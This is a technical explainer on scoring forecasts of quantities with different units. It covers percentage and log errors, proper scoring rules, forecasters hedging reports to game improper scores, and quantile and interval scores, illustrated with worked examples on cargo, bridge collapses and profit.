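# Scoring forecasts of quantities with different units and scales

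## The problem of averaging errors in different units

Forecast evaluation, which meteorologists call forecast verification, judges a forecaster or forecasting method by comparing forecasts with what later happened. A single forecast is poor evidence because luck affects it too much, so evaluators usually collect many forecasts, calculate a penalty for each error and average the penalties. This is straightforward if every forecast concerns the same sort of quantity, such as tomorrow's maximum temperature in degrees. But if the forecasts mix tonnes, dollars and numbers of accidents, averaging the raw errors means adding up quantities that have no common unit.

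Sets of forecasting questions often mix units and scales. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests language models on 1,000 numerical questions generated from news articles. One asks for the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply (117.6 million ounces), and another for the number of confirmed deaths in the crash of Air India flight 171 (260). A company that wants one method for forecasting all its sales and cash-flow figures has the same problem.

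### Three quantities and two forecasters

The examples throughout are three invented quantities: the cargo a port handles in a year, the number of bridges that collapse in a country next year, and a firm's yearly profit. One forecaster believes the following about them.

| Quantity | Belief | Likely range | Expected absolute error if she reports the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo, in tonnes | Lognormal, median 2 million, standard deviation 0.5 in natural logs | 0.88 to 4.55 million (90%) | 868,000 |
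| Bridge collapses | Poisson, mean 2 | 0 to 4 (95%) | 1.08 |
| Profit, in millions of dollars | Normal, mean 5, standard deviation 20 | −28 to 38 (90%) | 16.0 |

Lognormal means that the logarithm of the cargo follows a bell curve, so she expresses her uncertainty as a factor. A standard deviation of 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.65 up or down. The Poisson distribution is the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, and here it gives a 13.5% chance of no collapse. She also gives the firm a 40% chance of making a loss. These possible zero and negative values matter later because several popular scores fail on them.

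The plain average of the three absolute errors depends almost entirely on the cargo question, which supplies 99.998% of the expected total. If she knew the exact bridge count and profit in advance, her average penalty would fall by only about 6, from roughly 289,000.

The choice of unit is also arbitrary, and it can change the ranking. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each gave one number per question, and the port then handled 2.3 million tonnes, three bridges collapsed and the firm lost 10 million dollars.

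| | Ana's forecast | Ana's error | Ben's forecast | Ben's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo (tonnes) | 2,400,000 | 100,000 | 2,410,000 | 110,000 |
| Bridge collapses | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Profit (millions of dollars) | 20 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Average error, cargo in tonnes | | 33,344 | | 36,670 |
| Average error, cargo in kilotonnes | | 44.3 | | 40.3 |

Ana wins in tonnes and Ben wins in kilotonnes, with the same forecasts and the same outcomes.

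The M-competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared methods of extrapolating 1001 time series, mostly economic and demographic. One later analyst declared a Bayesian method the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error). *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) recounts that Chris Chatfield then showed that five of the series dominated the RMSE rankings and the other 996 hardly affected them. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) reached the same conclusion about mean squared error and attributed it to effects of scale.

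Armstrong and Collopy also measured how unstable such a ranking is. They split some of the competition's series into subsamples, ranked the forecasting methods in each, and checked how well the rankings agreed. Under RMSE, the average rank correlation between subsamples was 0.20, and in one of the four tests it was negative. The average was 0.70 under a much cruder measure, the share of series on which a method beat a forecast of no change. They calculated that RMSE would need 170 series to rank methods as consistently as the cruder measure did with 18. Absolute errors have the same weakness, but squaring the errors makes it worse.

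### What a fair average might mean

People who complain about such averages may want any of three different things, and a method can deliver one without the others.

One desirable property is independence from the choice of unit. Most ordinary penalties have it on a single question. Ana's cargo forecast beats Ben's in tonnes, kilotonnes or pounds, because the conversion multiplies both errors by the same number. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, call a score homogeneous if multiplying the forecast and outcome by a factor multiplies the expected score by a fixed power of that factor. Switching from knots to kilometres per hour therefore doesn't change which wind speed forecast has the better homogeneous score. But when scores for cargo, bridges and profit are summed, converting the units of only one term can change which forecaster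 has the better total.

Averaging errors can also give large quantities more weight than small ones, even when every question uses the same unit. For example, a small jetty with a median of 20,000 tonnes and the same proportional uncertainty as the port would count for a hundredth as much as the port. Converting both to kilotonnes would change neither this ratio nor any ranking. Dividing each error by the size of the quantity would fix the problem.

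Dividing errors by size would not give hard and easy questions equal weight. A second port might also have a median of 2 million tonnes, but with long contracts that keep the standard deviation of its log cargo to 0.05. Its expected absolute error would be about 80,000 tonnes, compared with 868,000 tonnes at the first port. Because the medians are equal, dividing by them would still leave the first port with about eleven times the weight.

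Bolin and Wallin work through a similar case with two normally distributed variables, one with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the other of 1. They score forecasts of both with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a popular penalty for full distributions. A model that does better on the more uncertain variable will probably get the better average score, even if it does much worse on the other. In spatial statistics, this favours models that do well at isolated measuring stations, where predictions are vaguest, over models that do well where there is plenty of data. The evaluation in *LLM as Forecasting Planner* (2026) puts every domain on a common scale by subtracting the domain's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The hardest domains would still have dominated an arithmetic mean of the errors, so it uses a geometric mean.

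Difficulty also makes it risky to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as directly comparable only over the same set of situations, since otherwise the predictability of the questions is mixed up with the forecaster's skill. In a simulation, one can separate the two. The November edition of *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts about simulated worlds, subtracts from each penalty the one that the true distribution would have earned. The remainder is avoidable error, but it is still in the question's unit, so the benchmark also has to divide it by a fixed scale.

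None of the three is always desirable. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases in counties of different population. If every county has equal weight, a person in a small county counts for more than a person in a large one. Armstrong and Collopy make a similar point about business. A firm's losses from bad inventory forecasts are in dollars, but a relative measure gives the same credit for cutting an error from 10 to 5 as from 40 to 20. A shipping company that cares about total tonnage should probably let the big port dominate the average. Whoever sets up the evaluation has to choose the weights deliberately, because in an average of raw errors they depend on the units and scales of the quantities.

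### The forms a forecast can take

The forecaster can state her belief about the cargo in more or less detail. A point forecast is one number, such as 2 million tonnes. An interval gives a range and the probability that the cargo falls within it, such as 90% for 0.88 to 4.55 million. A set of quantiles gives several cut-off values, each with the probability that the cargo falls below it. Hers are 0.88, 1.43, 2.00, 2.80 and 4.55 million at 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%. A predictive distribution gives a probability for every possible value. She cannot state an exact 90% interval starting at zero for bridge collapses, because they are counted in whole numbers and she gives 0 to 3 a probability of 86% and 0 to 4 a probability of 95%.

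The form of a forecast limits which scores can be used. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) pairs absolute and squared error with point forecasts, the quantile score with quantiles, and the CRPS with full distributions. The software package described in *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) offers the logarithmic score for predictive distributions but not for sets of quantiles, because that score needs the probability density at the outcome. Qin and Andriushchenko chose intervals as a compromise because intervals make uncertainty explicit and are easier to obtain than full distributions.

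### Scoring rules and the best report

A scoring rule is a formula $S(P, y)$ that turns a forecast $P$ and an outcome $y$ into a penalty. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, present it as a game against Nature: the player quotes a distribution, Nature reveals the value, and the player pays. When she has to choose her quote she does not know $y$, but she has beliefs about it. If her belief is the distribution $Q$, the penalty she expects from quoting $P$ is the average over outcomes drawn from $Q$:

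$$S(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}\,[S(P,Y)].$$

A forecaster's best report is the $P$ that minimizes her expected penalty $S(P,Q)$, where $Q$ is her true belief. This report is called the Bayes act or Bayes rule. A scoring rule is proper if $S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$ for all $P$ and $Q$, meaning that no report has a lower expected penalty than her true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty.

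Suppose the profit question asks for a full distribution, but the evaluator scores only the squared distance between its mean and the outcome. This rule is proper, because no report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it is not strictly proper, because it ignores the spread of the distribution. A forecaster who reports a mean of 5 million and a standard deviation of 1 million gets the same score as one who reports the same mean and a standard deviation of 20 million.

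Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea of proper scoring rules to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with first stating the property clearly, in 1956.

An improper rule can be very easy to exploit. Suppose the organisers want a unit-free penalty for the profit question. They ask for a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and set the penalty to $(y-m)^2/s^2$, the squared miss divided by the stated variance. The dollars cancel, and a forecaster who states more uncertainty gets a smaller penalty for the same miss. Our forecaster believes in a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 20. If she reports the mean honestly, her expected penalty is $400/s^2$, which is 1 for the honest $s = 20$, 0.25 for $s =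 40$ and 0.01 for $s = 200$. A larger stated variance always lowers the expected penalty, so there is no best report, as Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) observe of this rule in *Properization*. If the organisers cap the variance, the best report puts it at the cap, whatever she believes. Reporting something other than one's belief to get a better score is called hedging.

Other rules create the opposite incentive. One seemingly natural way to extend absolute error to distributions is to set the penalty to the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast. For the cargo, her honest lognormal distribution has an expected penalty of about 1.25 million tonnes. If she pretends to be certain of exactly 2 million, the expected penalty drops to 0.87 million. Brehmer and Gneiting show that the best report under this rule is always a spike at the median, so the rule rewards forecasters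 for hiding all their uncertainty.

A forecaster who must report a single number does best to report the mean of their distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. For the cargo these are 2.27 million and 2 million tonnes, so "your best single guess" is an incomplete instruction. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) illustrates the problem with a simulated volatile asset over 100,000 days. A statistician who knows how the simulation works forecasts the true mean every day, while a "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The pessimist's average absolute error is slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.97. Had the statistician known the scoring formula and reported medians, her error would have been 0.86. Gneiting recommends that the evaluator either announce the formula beforehand or name the feature of the distribution to report, such as the mean, and then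 use a score that matches it.

### Calibration and sharpness

Predictive distributions are also judged by their calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so over many questions, 90% intervals should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are, whatever the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that a forecaster should aim for the greatest sharpness that calibration allows.

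Their simulation shows why calibration alone is not enough. Each day it draws a number $\mu$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and forecasts the second distribution, whose 90% interval is 3.3 wide. A "climatological" forecaster ignores $\mu$ and forecasts the long-run distribution every day, which has mean 0, variance 2 and a 90% interval 4.7 wide. Both forecasters' intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time, but the ideal forecaster's are more useful because they are narrower.

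Calibration is easier to measure across mixed units, because an interval either contains the outcome or misses it, and each question counts once whether it concerns ounces or deaths. Qin and Andriushchenko can therefore report without any rescaling that none of the eleven models they tested reached 90% coverage, and that the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. They also point out that an interval from minus to plus infinity would achieve perfect coverage. A useful forecast must also be sharp, and sharpness is measured in the units of the question. The cargo interval above is 3.7 million tonnes wide and the profit interval 66 million dollars. Requiring a score's expected value to stay the same when forecast and truth are shifted and stretched together does not solve the problem, because Bolin and Wallin note that such a score would have to disregard sharpness.

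### The question to put to every method

Every method of combining unlike quantities rescales something, so it is worth checking which report each one rewards once any division or reweighting of the original penalty is included. Brehmer and Gneiting show that multiplying a proper score by a weight that can depend on the outcome makes the score improper unless the weight is constant, and that the best report shifts towards the outcomes with more weight. Dividing each penalty by the actual cargo, to stop large ports from dominating, applies such a weight. Gneiting and Raftery similarly warn that skill scores, which compare a forecaster's average penalty with that of a reference forecast, are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

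Requiring a proper scoring rule does not settle the choice either. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper rules may rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, because they penalize each kind of mistake differently. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so an evaluator who has ruled out hedging must still decide how much weight to give each question.

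## Fractional error of single-number forecasts

The simplest way to average errors in different units is to express each one as a fraction. If a forecaster predicts 2.4 million tonnes and the port handles 2.3 million, the forecast is about 4% too high, and an evaluator can average that 4% with percentage errors in forecasts of bridges or profit. Evaluators disagree about what to divide the error by. Below, $x$ is the forecast and $y$ is the outcome.

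| Penalty | Formula | Forecast is half the outcome | Forecast is double the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert x-y\rvert / y$ | 50% | 100% |
| Relative error | $\lvert x-y\rvert / x$ | 100% | 50% |
| Symmetric percentage error | $2\lvert x-y\rvert / (x+y)$ | 67% | 67% |

None of the three has a unit. Switching from tonnes to kilotonnes divides both $x$ and $y$ by 1,000, and the factors of 1,000 cancel. Ana beat Ben when the port counted in tonnes and lost when it counted in kilotonnes, but the unit doesn't affect percentage errors. Ana's percentage errors are 4.3% on cargo, 100% on bridges and 300% on profit (dividing by the size of the loss), an average of 135%. Ben's are 4.8%, 33% and 100%, an average of 46%.

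Fractional error is the same in two units only if they share a zero. A forecast of 20°C on a day that reaches 10°C is 100% too high, but in Fahrenheit the same forecast, 68°F against 50°F, is 36% too high.

The table also shows that percentage error is asymmetric. A forecast that is too low can't have a percentage error above 100% unless it is negative, while the error of one that is too high has no upper limit. Relative error has the opposite bias. People regularly get this backwards. Rob Hyndman admits in *Errors on percentage errors*, his history of the subject on Hyndsight, that his 2006 paper with Anne Koehler made this mistake. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (2026) picks its models mainly by percentage error and wrongly describes it as harsher on forecasts that are too low.

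Part of the confusion is that "symmetric" can mean giving equal penalties to forecasts that miss by the same amount or to forecasts that miss by the same factor. Percentage error is symmetric in the first sense. If the outcome is 10, forecasts of 9 and 11 both have an error of 10%. The symmetric version gives them errors of 10.5% and 9.5%, but it penalizes a forecast of half the outcome and a forecast of double equally. A forecaster doesn't know the outcome when she picks her number, though, so her incentives depend on the penalty she expects given her beliefs.

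### Deriving the best report

Suppose a penalty has the form $w(y)\,S(x,y)$, where $S$ is some ordinary penalty and $w$ is a positive weight that depends only on the outcome. If her belief has the density $f$, her expected penalty is

$$\int w(y)\,S(x,y)\,f(y)\,dy \;=\; C\int S(x,y)\,g(y)\,dy, \qquad g(y)=\frac{w(y)f(y)}{C}, \qquad C=\int w(y)f(y)\,dy.$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $x$, so the forecast that minimizes the left side also minimizes the integral on the right. That integral is the expected unweighted penalty under the belief $g$, so the weight makes a forecaster who believes $f$ act as if she believed $g$. Gneiting proves this as a general theorem whose only serious condition is that $C$ is finite.

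Percentage error is absolute error divided by the outcome $y$. A forecaster minimizes her expected absolute error by reporting the median of her probability density $f(y)$. She therefore minimizes her expected percentage error by reporting the median of a density proportional to $f(y)/y$, which statisticians call the (−1)-median. This density gives more weight to small outcomes than $f(y)$ does, which lowers the forecast.

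Relative error needs one more step, because it divides by the forecast and the theorem only covers weights that depend on the outcome. The trick is to rewrite it:

$$\frac{\lvert x-y\rvert}{x} \;=\; y\,\left\lvert \frac1x-\frac1y \right\rvert .$$

The factor after the $y$ is the absolute error between two reciprocals. Taking reciprocals reverses the order of positive numbers but still leaves half the probability on each side of the median, so the ordinary median would be the best forecast under this factor alone. Relative error also weights by $y$, so its best forecast is the median of a density proportional to $y f(y)$.

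The textbook chapter *Error measures* calculates the expected percentage error of several forecasts of a fair die roll. The expected error is 71% for a forecast of 3.5, the mean, 61% for 3 and 52% for 2. The theorem also gives 2 as the best forecast, without any search. Weighting the faces by 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on puts 41% of the weight on one and 20% on two, so the weighted median is 2. Under relative error, the weights are 1 to 6 and the best forecast is 5.

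For a lognormal belief the answer has a neat form. Let $z=\ln y$, which she believes follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. Weighting by $y^k$ multiplies the density by $e^{kz}$, and completing the square in the exponent gives

$$-\frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2s^2}+kz \;=\; -\frac{(z-\mu-ks^2)^2}{2s^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The result is a bell curve of the same width with its centre moved by $ks^2$. Percentage error has $k=-1$, so the best report is the true median times $e^{-s^2}$. Relative error has $k=1$, so the factor is $e^{s^2}$. With $s=0.5$ the factors are 0.78 and 1.28, so a forecaster who believes the median is 2 million tonnes should report 1.56 million under percentage error and 2.57 million under relative error. West (2020), in *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, notes that the lower number is the mode of the lognormal, its most likely value.

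| Cargo forecast (million tonnes) | Expected percentage error | Expected relative error | Expected symmetric error | Expected absolute log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.56 | 38.3% | 61.0% | 42.7% | 0.448 |
| 2.00 (her median) | 43.4% | 43.4% | 38.4% | 0.399 |
| 2.57 | 61.0% | 38.3% | 42.7% | 0.448 |

The distortion depends on the square of her uncertainty. At the second port, where long contracts keep $s$ at 0.05, percentage error moves the best report by only a quarter of a percent. With $s=1$ and the same median of 2 million, she should report 0.74 million under percentage error and 5.4 million under relative error. Someone who sees "1.56 million" can't tell whether the forecaster has a median of 2 million and a lot of uncertainty or is nearly sure of 1.56 million. Squaring the fractional error lowers the best report further, to $\mathbb{E}[1/Y]/\mathbb{E}[1/Y^2]$, which is 1.37 million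 tonnes in the original example.

Symmetric percentage error looks good in this table because it depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome, and a lognormal belief is balanced around its median in ratios. It doesn't reward the median in general. Its penalty can't go above 200% for positive quantities, so it is nearly the same for a large miss and a much larger one. If she gives 40% probability to an outcome of 1, 20% to 10 and 40% to 100, she expects a lower symmetric error from reporting either 1 or 100 (111%) than from reporting the median, 10 (131%).

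Absolute log error, $\lvert \ln x-\ln y\rvert$, avoids this. Taking logarithms preserves order and so preserves the median, which makes the median the best report for any belief about a positive quantity. Here it is 2 million tonnes. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, recommends the logarithm of forecast over outcome because choosing methods by percentage error systematically picks those whose predictions are too low. If the evaluator squares the log error, the best report is the geometric mean, which equals the median for a lognormal.

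This bias also appears in real forecasts. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* compares ways of combining analysts' stock price forecasts. Methods that always give lower estimates than the mean or median generally score better on percentage error, and methods that give higher estimates score better on relative error.

### Gneiting's simulation

Gneiting's simulated asset shows how large this effect can be. It is the asset on which the pessimist's constant forecast of 0.05 narrowly beat the statistician's true mean on absolute error. Its value on day $t$ is $Y_t=Z_t^2$, where $Z_t$ is normal with mean zero and a variance $\sigma_t^2$ that changes daily. Each day's variance is the sum of three quarters of the previous day's variance, a fifth of the previous day's value and a constant 0.05. A big move today therefore makes a big move tomorrow more likely, as in financial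 markets. The long-run average value is 1, and the statistician's forecast for each day is $\sigma_t^2$. There are two other forecasters, an optimist who always forecasts 5 and "Mr. Bayes", who knows what the statistician knows, learns the scoring formula in advance and gives the best forecast for it. The scores are averages over 100,000 forecasts, and a fractional error of 1.00 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
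|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician's average percentage error is 18 times the pessimist's, because the value being forecast is a square and is often extremely close to zero. On about one day in 125, the value falls below a ten-thousandth of that day's mean, and the statistician's error is then at least about 10,000 times the value. Such days account for almost all of the average. On these days the percentage error is very nearly $x/y$, so it is almost proportional to the forecast. In line with this, the optimist's forecast is 100 times the pessimist's, and so is the optimist's average percentage error.

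Mr. Bayes wins on percentage error by forecasting $10^{-10}$ every day. A forecast this close to zero has an error of almost exactly 100%, whatever the outcome. No forecast is optimal here, because $f(y)/y$ has an infinite integral and a smaller positive forecast always does better.

Relative error, which divides the absolute error by the forecast, gives the optimist a better score than the statistician, who forecasts the true mean. The optimist's forecast of 5 has a relative error above 100% only if the value exceeds 10, while the pessimist scores very badly because the error is divided by a forecast of 0.05. In this example, the forecast with the lowest expected relative error is 2.366 times the true mean. Held and Meyer (2018), in *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data*, repeat Gneiting's warning to epidemic forecasters because percentage error is common in influenza forecasting.

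### Outcomes at or below zero

The expected percentage error can be infinite even when the outcome is never exactly zero. If her density for the outcome stays above some positive level as $y$ approaches zero, the expected error is infinite for every forecast except zero itself. The lognormal cargo belief gives a finite expected error because its density vanishes quickly near zero. West notes that a log-t belief, which has fatter tails on the log scale, gives an infinite one, even though it never allows an outcome of exactly zero.

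If the forecaster predicts zero profit, her percentage error is exactly 100% whatever the firm earns or loses. Any other forecast has an infinite expected penalty, because her belief about profit has plenty of density around zero. Her best report is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if she expected a profit of 30 million with the same uncertainty. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) shows that fitted models behave the same way. When outcomes can be negative or positive, the model trained on percentage error predicts zero or a value very close to it.

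Symmetric percentage error does no better on profits. With the formula in the table, a forecast profit of 9 million and an actual loss of 10 million give a denominator of −1 million and a penalty of −3,800%, which is lower than the 0% a perfect forecast gets. Hyndsight notes that several published versions have this flaw, and prefers the version that divides by $\lvert x\rvert+\lvert y\rvert$ if anyone must use the measure. That version stays between 0 and 200%, but it is always 200% when forecast and outcome have opposite signs. If the firm makes a loss, forecasts of a one-dollar profit and a billion-dollar profit get the same penalty.

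The bridge count has a 13.5% chance of being exactly zero, in which case percentage error divides by zero. Each of the several common fixes changes which number is best to report.

The crudest fix is to skip questions where the outcome was zero, which *Error measures* says some forecasting software does. The forecaster's predictions for years without a collapse then don't affect her score. Her best report is 1, even though her mean and median are both 2.

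Another option is to put a floor under the denominator. *A Predict-then-Correct Loop Based on Few-Shot Continuous Contextual Bandit for Demand Forecasting* (2026) divides by the outcome or by a small positive constant, whichever is larger. The choice of constant can change which forecast scores best. For the bridges, zero is the best forecast with any floor below about 0.27. With a floor of 0.01, the expected penalty is about 2,750% for an honest forecast of 2 and 86% for a forecast of zero.

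West discusses a zero-adjusted error that equals the forecast $x$ when the outcome is zero. Forecasting 1 when no bridge collapses then gives the same error as forecasting 0 when one does. Zero is the best forecast whenever the probability of zero is at least as large as the sum of $p(y)/y$ over the positive outcomes, where $p(y)$ is the probability of $y$. Under her belief, the probability of zero is smaller than that sum, and she should forecast 1. In a safer country with a Poisson mean of 0.75 collapses, the median is 1 but the best forecast is 0. West suggests using $x/(1+x)$ as the error for zero outcomes if the first version favors zero forecasts too strongly. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (2021) uses this alternative for sales data, and finds that the best forecast can still often be zero when low values are likely.

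Symmetric percentage error is defined when the outcome is zero and the forecast is positive, but it is then 200% however close the forecast was. Relative error is likewise 100% for every positive forecast when the outcome is zero, and it is infinite when the forecast is zero and the outcome is positive. Absolute log error can't be computed if either the forecast or the outcome is zero.

These cases are common. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, found infinite or undefined values on ordinary series such as the monthly sales of a lubricant, and proposed dividing by the size of past errors instead. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, compared Google's TimesFM-3 forecasting model with classical methods and moved percentage error to a supplement because it is undefined on their simulated series of occasional sales. *Convolution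 of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) calculated percentage error for a large set of expert judgements. The worst expert's average was over one million, so the paper limited its comparison to the 326 experts who scored below 2.

### How much each question counts

Percentage error gives a big port and a small jetty equal weight, but it gives hard questions more weight than easy ones. If a forecaster's best reports have expected percentage errors of 38% for one port and 4% for an easier one with long contracts, the first port counts nearly ten times as much toward her score.

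The weights also depend on how each question turns out, and questions that happen to have small outcomes dominate the average. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives an example from bicycle hire in Seoul, where the average error was 14.6 bicycles and the average percentage error was 16.6%. An error of 14 bicycles may hardly matter at a busy time, but errors in quiet periods have the most effect on the average percentage error.

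Whether a score should weight percentage errors equally for large and small quantities depends on how the forecasts will be used. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares three sets of predictions for areas of different sizes. In the baseline set, every prediction is off by 2%. In the second set, the predictions improve for every area except the smallest, and the average percentage error rises to 2.5%. In the third, the prediction for the largest area gets much worse while the others generally improve, and the average falls to 1.97%. A loss that gives more weight to large areas ranks the three sets in the opposite order from the average percentage error.

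*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) rejects percentage error for the COVID-19 Forecast Hub on similar grounds, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur.

 

Some companies divide the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all outcomes, which weights each percentage error by the size of the outcome. The result is still a percentage, and it is defined even when a few outcomes are zero. But the outcomes must all be in the same unit, because quantities in different units, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of bridges, can't be added.

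### When percentage error is defensible

Percentage error has lasted because people understand it: a manager can be told that a forecast was 12% out without further explanation. Gneiting collected four surveys of businesses, in which the share using it rose from 9% in 1982 to 52% in 1995 and was still 44% in 2007. *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* gives ease of communication as one reason for choosing it. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, preferred the symmetric version, along with mean squared error, for reporting the results of a particular method.

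There is also evidence that the choice of measure often matters little. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* ranked forecasting methods under the common measures in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between the rankings. This is reassuring for someone choosing between competent automatic methods on well-behaved series, but less so if forecasters know the scoring formula and can submit any number they like, or if some outcomes are near zero.

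The best defence of percentage error is that it may match the user's actual loss. If a client's loss is proportional to the error as a share of the outcome, so that being 10% out costs the same on a small shipment as on a large one, then 1.56 million tonnes is the right number to give that client, and a forecaster who reports it for that reason isn't cheating.

Gneiting accepts this if the forecaster knows the formula in advance. An evaluator who instead asks for a particular statistic, such as the median, needs a penalty whose expected value that statistic minimizes, which Gneiting calls a consistent one. Absolute error and absolute log error are consistent for the median, but percentage error is not. If the evaluator neither discloses the formula nor names a statistic, and picks the measure afterwards, the ranking partly depends on who guessed the formula.

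The rule still applies when forecasts are judged by several measures at once. Gneiting gives the example of the US Census Bureau, which planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including root mean squared error and mean percentage error. One set of estimates can't be best for both, since the mean minimizes expected squared error and the (−1)-median minimizes expected percentage error. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, likewise says that judging one point forecast by several measures usually makes no sense. Gneiting suggests letting forecasters submit a separate number for each measure. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) does this for supermarket sales, using the median for absolute error and the (−1)-median for percentage error.

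An evaluator who collects full predictive distributions can calculate the (−1)-median of each one for the forecasters and score that number. Gneiting proves that any consistent penalty becomes a proper scoring rule when used this way, so a forecaster can't improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. The rule isn't strictly proper, though, because different distributions with the same (−1)-median get the same score. For example, a lognormal cargo forecast with a median of 2 million tonnes and $s=0.5$ scores the same as a forecast of 1.56 million tonnes with certainty.

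## Quantile and interval scores

Two forecasters who both submit a forecast of 2 million tonnes get the same penalty, even if one is nearly certain and the other is guessing. To reward a forecaster for knowing how uncertain the cargo is, the evaluator has to ask for more than one number, usually a set of quantiles.

### The penalty for one quantile

The quantile score, or pinball loss, charges for the distance between the stated cut-off $q$ and the outcome $y$, at a rate that depends on the direction of the miss. For the quantile at level $\tau$ it is

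$$QS_\tau(q,y)=\begin{cases}2\tau\,(y-q) & \text{if } y>q,\\ 2(1-\tau)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y\le q.\end{cases}$$

At $\tau=0.95$, each tonne by which the outcome exceeds the cut-off adds 1.9 to the score, and each tonne by which it falls below adds 0.1. At $\tau=0.5$ both rates are 1, and the score is the absolute error. Many authors leave out the factor of 2, which doesn't affect rankings.

Suppose the forecaster's belief has density $f$ and cumulative distribution function $F$, so that $F(q)$ is the probability she gives to an outcome of at most $q$. Her expected penalty is

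$$L(q)=2\tau\int_q^\infty (y-q)f(y)\,dy+2(1-\tau)\int_{-\infty}^q (q-y)f(y)\,dy.$$

Raising $q$ slightly shrinks the first integral at the rate $1-F(q)$ and enlarges the second at the rate $F(q)$, so

$$L'(q)=-2\tau\,(1-F(q))+2(1-\tau)F(q)=2\,(F(q)-\tau).$$

The slope is negative while $F(q)$ is below $\tau$ and positive once it is above, so the best report is the forecaster's true quantile, where $F(q)=\tau$. For the cargo at 95%, that is 4.55 million tonnes. This holds for a belief distribution of any shape, as long as the expected penalty is finite.

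### Two quantiles make an interval

A central 90% interval has the 5% quantile at its lower end and the 95% quantile at its upper end. In general, a central interval with probability $1-\alpha$ runs from the quantile $l$ at level $\alpha/2$ to the quantile $u$ at level $1-\alpha/2$. Adding the two quantile scores and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972:

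$$IS_\alpha = (u-l)+\frac{2}{\alpha}\times(\text{distance from } y \text{ to the interval}).$$

To check this, suppose the outcome $y$ is inside the interval. The lower quantile then scores $\alpha(y-l)$ and the upper one $\alpha(u-y)$, which add up to $\alpha$ times the width. If $y$ is below $l$, the sum is $\alpha$ times the width plus $2(l-y)$, and dividing by $\alpha$ gives the width plus $(2/\alpha)(l-y)$.

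Each end of the interval affects only one of the two quantile scores, so the forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by stating both quantiles honestly. These quantiles leave a probability of $\alpha/2$ beyond each end. For a 90% interval, raising the upper end by one tonne always adds one tonne to the penalty, and subtracts 20 tonnes whenever the outcome lies above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of such an outcome falls to one in twenty.

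Here are three intervals that she could submit for the cargo as her 90% interval. The penalties are in millions of tonnes.

| Submitted interval | Probability she gives it | Penalty if cargo is 2.3 million | Penalty if cargo is 5.0 million | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 to 4.55 (honest) | 90% | 3.67 | 12.67 | 4.99 |
| 1.43 to 2.80 | 50% | 1.37 | 45.37 | 8.58 |
| 0.62 to 6.40 | 98% | 5.78 | 5.78 | 6.05 |

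If the cargo is 2.3 million tonnes, the honest interval contains it and the score is just the interval's width. If the cargo is 5.0 million, the interval misses by 0.45 million, which adds a penalty of 9 million. The narrow interval scores best if the cargo is ordinary and the wide one scores best if it is exceptional, so an evaluator can't recognise an honest forecaster from one or two questions.

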